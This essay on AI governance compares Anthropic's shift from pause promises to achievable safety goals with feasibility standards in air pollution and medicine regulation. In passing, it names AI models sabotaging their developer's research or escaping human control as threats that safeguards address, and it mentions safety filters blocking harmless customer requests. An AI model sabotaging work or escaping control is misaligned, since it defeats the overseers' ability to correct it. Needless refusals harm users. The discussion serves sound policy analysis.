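Many regulators base limits on what is feasible. Morag Levine (2024) describes such standards as central to air pollution control around the world. Legal scholars have argued for decades over whether these standards are a sensible way to protect people. A similar argument about AI began in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with plans and goals that it expected to achieve.

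### Karnofsky's case for achievable commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, thought it was a mistake to turn the safeguards that would make AI safe directly into one company's promises without asking whether the company could keep them. He had no objection to working out what those safeguards were, and the policy still recommends them to the whole industry.

Security was the clearest example. People generally took the old policy to mean that Anthropic would protect its most capable models from theft by state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of building such models within two years. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could have that protection ready in time only by pausing development, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

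Karnofsky argues that a promise like this makes planning worse. The ASL-3 safeguards were demanding but concrete. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to manipulate without a policy like the RSP. He thinks the policy helped mainly because a public goal got many departments to cooperate. Engineers had to fit the filters into products, for example, while other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked. At the next level, staff could only try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement didn't apply soon. Karnofsky compares this to running a race, where a runner will finish faster by aiming for a personal best than for a world record.

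The old promise also made it harder to be honest about risk. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to stop work. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell short of the thresholds or that safeguards were on track, but doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements.

Finally, Karnofsky expected a pause by one company to achieve little. A developer may become unable to show that its models are safe long before anyone can show that they are dangerous. Anthropic reached this "grey zone" for biological weapons in May 2025 and was still in it nine months later. A company that paused then might look alarmist, and some of its rivals would see a chance to overtake it. Karnofsky also found that governments are much more willing to require safeguards that companies already use, so adopting many workable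 safeguards could do more to advance regulation than promising ideal ones.

This is a strong argument against promises that nobody intends to keep, but a weaker one for setting goals by what seems achievable. Karnofsky's best example of a framework driving progress is ASL-3, and Karnofsky says Anthropic derived that goal from what would make the risk low and learned only later that it could meet most of it. If in 2023 the company had promised only what it was confident of achieving, it might have promised less. Anthropic met one of its new goals almost three months early, which could mean that the new approach works or that the goal was too easy.

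Karnofsky also helps explain why, in May 2025, Anthropic excluded more insiders from the threats its security standard covers. Some staff had believed ASL-3 required the company to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model. Karnofsky thinks this was unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic's published reason was that such thefts added little to the risk, but at least one person closely involved in the policy was evidently concerned about feasibility.

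### Driesen's defence of feasibility in law

Driesen (2005), in *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection*, defends what he calls the feasibility principle, under which regulators should reduce serious hazards as far as they can without causing widespread plant closures.

Driesen (2011), *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation*, illustrates the reasoning with an example. Suppose an industry would have to spend $10 million to prevent one death from cancer. If it sells a million televisions a year, it can add $10 to the price of each, and nobody suffers much. But if the same expense would close much of the industry, 10,000 people might lose their jobs, and with them their colleagues and sense of control. Driesen thinks a regulator should require the safeguard in the first case and could reasonably decide against it in the second.

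A simple cost-benefit analysis would give the same result in both cases because the total cost is the same. The safeguard would probably not be justified in either, since US agencies typically valued a life at less than $10 million when Driesen wrote. The feasibility principle is therefore often stricter than cost-benefit analysis.

Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, gives a moral reason for this strictness. The people injured by an activity are often not the people who profit from it, so it is wrong to treat their injuries as one more cost to subtract from the total benefit. According to Keating, a safety standard normally allows the least risk, a feasibility standard allows more, and a cost-benefit standard allows the most.

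Neither scholar's defence fully supports Anthropic's position. Driesen and Keating ask whether an industry can survive a rule that applies to all its members. Anthropic asked what it could do alone without falling behind its rivals, and a safeguard is much more likely to fail that test. A regulator using Driesen's principle might require every developer to have Level 4 security, even if that slowed them all down, as long as it didn't put most of them out of business.

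Driesen also relies on the fact that Congress chose the feasibility principle. Elected representatives decided how to divide the burden among workers, customers and people exposed to pollution, which is a political question. AI companies decide for themselves how much safety they can afford, and they profit if they decide on less.

### Objections from lawyers and economists

In *Against Feasibility Analysis*, Masur and Posner (2010) argue that basing limits on what an industry can achieve leads to both too much and too little regulation and has no moral justification. Regulators may require an expensive safeguard that does little good simply because an industry can afford it. They may also tolerate serious harm because preventing it would close factories.

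Driesen replies that this criticism assumes its own conclusion. Masur and Posner define the right amount of regulation by comparing costs with benefits, but the two sides disagree about whether to define it that way. The reply answers the complaint about expensive safeguards fairly well. It is less convincing when the harm is very large, because few moral theories would justify allowing a catastrophe to save an industry.

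Driesen admits that lenient rules for a harmful industry are troubling, but points out that many industries often contribute to the same problem. If one industry can't afford to cut its pollution, regulators can often make up for it by being stricter with the others. That could work for smog, but not for an AI model that could cause a catastrophe by itself, since no amount of caution elsewhere would make up for releasing it.

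Defenders of feasibility also disagree about why it is right. Waisman (2016) lists arguments from fairness, welfare, and the terms people would agree to live under, and thinks this disagreement has left the method open to attack.

Masur and Posner also object on practical grounds that officials can change what counts as feasible by changing which companies they include in an industry. The order in which officials introduce rules can also matter, because a company that has just paid to comply with one rule has less money left for the next. Driesen concedes that agencies have applied the method imperfectly, but replies that cost-benefit analysis has the same problems and others. To use it, officials must estimate how many people a rule would save and put a price on their lives.

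That reply is particularly strong for AI, where estimates of harm can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. But the first problem is also worse for AI. "Affordable" could mean that a developer stays in business, stays profitable or stays ahead of its rivals, and each meaning would lead to a different limit.

Another complaint is that feasibility analysis is limited to existing technology, so officials must choose between requiring today's controls and banning a substance. The 90% cut in car emissions that Congress ordered was a third option, and manufacturers eventually achieved it. That example is a good reply to Karnofsky's comparison with running, because it shows that a target that looks impossible can work if it applies to every competitor and companies can't easily get it changed. The RSP met neither condition, since it applied to only one company and that company could change it.

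Ackerman and Stewart, in *Reforming Environmental Law* (1988), are more concerned about waste. They argue that rules requiring the best available technology make every plant take similar measures, even when some could cut pollution much more cheaply than others. Of the 12 studies of air pollutants they cite, seven found that traditional rules cost more than four times as much as the cheapest way of achieving the same result. Four found that the rules cost about 75% more, and one found that they cost 7% more.

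They also think such rules give companies little reason to invent better controls and may even discourage them from doing so. The same could happen in AI, because a developer that shows a strict new filter is affordable raises the standard others expect it to meet.

Defenders of the existing rules replied that the rules had improved the environment and that a replacement would be too hard to administer. Ackerman and Stewart wanted to keep the system of pollution permits and add market incentives. That would be difficult to copy for AI, because a permit market needs a measurable unit to trade, such as a tonne of pollution, and nobody can measure a model's catastrophic risk that precisely.

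Their warning about priorities applies to both kinds of limit. They argue that regulating one pollutant as strictly as possible can leave an agency with too few resources to deal with a worse one. Karnofsky has a similar worry about ASL-3, which was derived from harm. The standard led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing the theft of its models, possibly leaving less effort for ordinary security improvements that would have protected the company against many kinds of attack.

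### Promises that change when they become costly

Critics of version 3.0 have focused more on trust than on economics. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi agrees that Anthropic shouldn't pause just because it once promised to, and thinks announcing the change early was better than waiting until the promise became inconvenient. But thezvi argues that the company still broke promises people had relied on, and that only statements of intent remain.

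As evidence, thezvi quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, who once told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Hubinger has since explained that he was describing the policy's conditions, not promising that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound them.

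The criticism matters even if nobody intended to mislead. A company's promise to pause can encourage rivals to promise the same, but only if they expect the company to keep its word when pausing is expensive. thezvi also worries that Anthropic's reasoning will give other developers an excuse to go ahead whatever the risk, because each can point to a competitor.

Karnofsky replies that the first policy was an early attempt at something new, and that rigid promises about a fast-changing technology can commit a company to the wrong thing. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect, which is good evidence that Anthropic didn't revise the policy on a whim. But the discussion happened inside the company, and nobody outside could have stopped the change. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, argues that the new commitments still carry some weight, partly because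 outsiders can verify more of them.

Habryka's view is probably the fairest. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic should never have published it, so the company was right to abandon it. People should still hold Anthropic accountable for breaking its promise, because otherwise companies have no reason to be careful about what they promise.

thezvi has promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. The training delay that the company announced in November 2026 is short, but the pause on general releases that Eadicicco reported could meet thezvi's test if it lasts. It is awkward for anyone who thinks a leading company will never slow down alone. Karnofsky's prediction was narrower, that no leading company would slow down much because of a policy like the RSP. That prediction still stands, because Amodei presented these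 steps as voluntary.

### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They preferred that the company openly drop the promise rather than pause or rely on the exception for reckless rivals, because they thought it was better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't follow.

They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps government action. They doubted that admitting to high risk in a report would have the same effect. But they had never thought a pause was likely, so they considered the loss smaller than other critics did.

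They also feared that other companies would weaken their commitments without producing reports like Anthropic's new ones. xAI removed its numerical limits four months later, though there is no evidence that it was following Anthropic's example.

Their strongest criticism is that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on what its rivals did. It could have set a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Both would have been cheap and entirely within its control. A company that says it will promise only what it can achieve should be willing to make promises like these.

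Williams and Freund added that if the real problem was a lack of collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. The company has since partly answered this criticism. In June it proposed that the government be able to block dangerous releases, and in November it published Amodei's principles for legislation.

### The three fields compared

Regulators of air pollution and medicines also make allowances for what is achievable, but they do so under different arrangements:

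| | Frontier AI | US air pollution | Impurities in medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit? | The developer | Congress and EPA | Regulators, following guidelines agreed with drug companies |
| Is there a separate, published figure for harm? | Definitions of severe harm, but no tolerable probability | Yes, air quality standards and cancer risk benchmarks | Yes, a safe daily dose or a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 |
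| What links exposure to harm? | Capability tests, a few trials, and records of past cyberattacks | Health studies and pollution measurements | Mostly animal studies and comparisons with similar chemicals |
| Who can grant an exception? | The developer | EPA, the President or Congress, depending on the rule | The regulator |
| Does the exception expire? | OpenAI's clause on rivals has no end date | Usually, but officials or Congress can extend it | Sometimes; FDA's current interim limits have only a date for reassessment |
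| Does anyone review the remaining risk later? | Anthropic does so every three to six months | EPA does for toxic pollutants, generally within eight years but sometimes late | Regulators revise limits when the evidence changes |

AI developers compare well on the last question. Anthropic reviews its remaining risk far more often than EPA does, and its August Risk Report includes a section on how its thresholds had changed since the previous report. The weakness is that the company itself sets the limit, decides whether an exception applies and writes the review. By contrast, when companies wanted to sell varenicline with more of an impurity than its usual limit allowed, they had to persuade FDA, which didn't profit from the sales.

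### Where the comparison fails

Air pollution and medicines expose millions of people to small, repeated doses. Scientists can estimate how the harm rises with the dose, and if a limit is too loose, they may eventually find out from the number of people who fall ill. Scientists have no such evidence about the worst dangers from AI. No one has a curve that relates a model's score on a biology test to a number of deaths, and a catastrophe might happen only once.

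This weakens the case for copying the rules on toxic air pollutants, under which companies first do what is feasible and EPA deals with the remaining risk later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feasible set of safeguards leaves a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year. There is a 92% chance of no catastrophe in the first eight years. A reviewer might then conclude that the safeguards were good enough, even though safeguards that left a yearly risk of one in a million would almost certainly have produced the same record. And if a catastrophe did happen, it would be too late to tighten the limit.

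The comparison works better for cyberattacks, which are frequent and often do damage that companies can repair. A developer could reasonably start with the best available safeguards and strengthen them as losses became visible. This would be a much worse plan for an engineered pandemic or an AI system that had escaped human control.

However, poor data also makes it harder to set a limit based on harm. The EPA issued only seven standards for toxic pollutants in the twenty years when the law required it to base them on health. If AI developers had to wait for a reliable estimate of deaths before adopting any safeguard, they might have none for years.

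One difference between factories and AI companies helps Karnofsky's argument. A factory that cuts its emissions makes the air cleaner whatever other factories do, but an AI company that blocks misuse may achieve little if attackers can switch to a rival's equally capable model. This applies only to misuse. A company that prevents its own models from sabotaging its research or escaping its control removes that danger even if its rivals do nothing. Competition is therefore a weaker excuse for poor safeguards against misaligned models than for poor filters against misuse.

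### What AI developers could still copy

The most useful lesson is to publish the limit based on harm beside the achievable one. A rule on hexavalent chromium, a metal compound that endangers workers' health, shows why. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA (2006), cut the permitted level by about 90%, from 52 to 5 micrograms per cubic metre, after analysing whether employers had the technology and money to comply. OSHA had earlier proposed a limit of 1, and the campaign group Public Citizen (2005) had argued that the evidence justified going at least that low. Workers who see only the final figure can't tell whether 5 is safe or just the best their employers could manage.

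In the invented example of biological attacks, the tolerable harm was 10 deaths a year, while the best available safeguards left 100. A developer that released the model anyway could publish both numbers and record a gap of 90 deaths a year. Because the number of attempted attacks was uncertain, the developer should also publish the range for that gap, from zero to 990 deaths a year. These figures would be rough, but the public could see from them what harm the company was accepting on its behalf.

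Anthropic publishes its own plans beside its recommendations to the industry, but readers can't see how much extra risk results from the gap between them. The company could add an estimate of that risk to its Risk Reports, and keep the old estimate on record whenever it changed the recommendations. Outsiders could then tell whether a change followed new evidence of harm or just made the gap look smaller.

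Developers also shouldn't be the only judges of what is feasible. Because there are only a few leading AI developers, an equivalent of EPA's rule about the cleanest 12% of plants would mean that each developer has to match the best of them. Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's better safeguards comes close to this, but the company makes the comparison itself. An outside judge could make the comparison only if all developers used the same tests, which they don't yet do.

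Exceptions should have an end date. For example, a company could release a model with safeguards that fall short of its target, then restrict access after six months unless the safeguards had improved or its board had publicly approved an extension. The FDA's repeated deadlines for nitrosamines show that extensions can become routine, but someone at least has to admit each time that the problem remains. This rule passes Karnofsky's test of being achievable because a company could adopt it without waiting for others.

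These measures aren't enough for irreversible harms, because a developer can publish a gap without closing it. In the vinyl chloride case, the court didn't let EPA use feasibility to justify a limit above the safe level. The same rule for AI would forbid the release of some models even if every developer had done its best. No company is likely to follow such a rule voluntarily while its rivals go ahead, so the rule would probably have to be a law.
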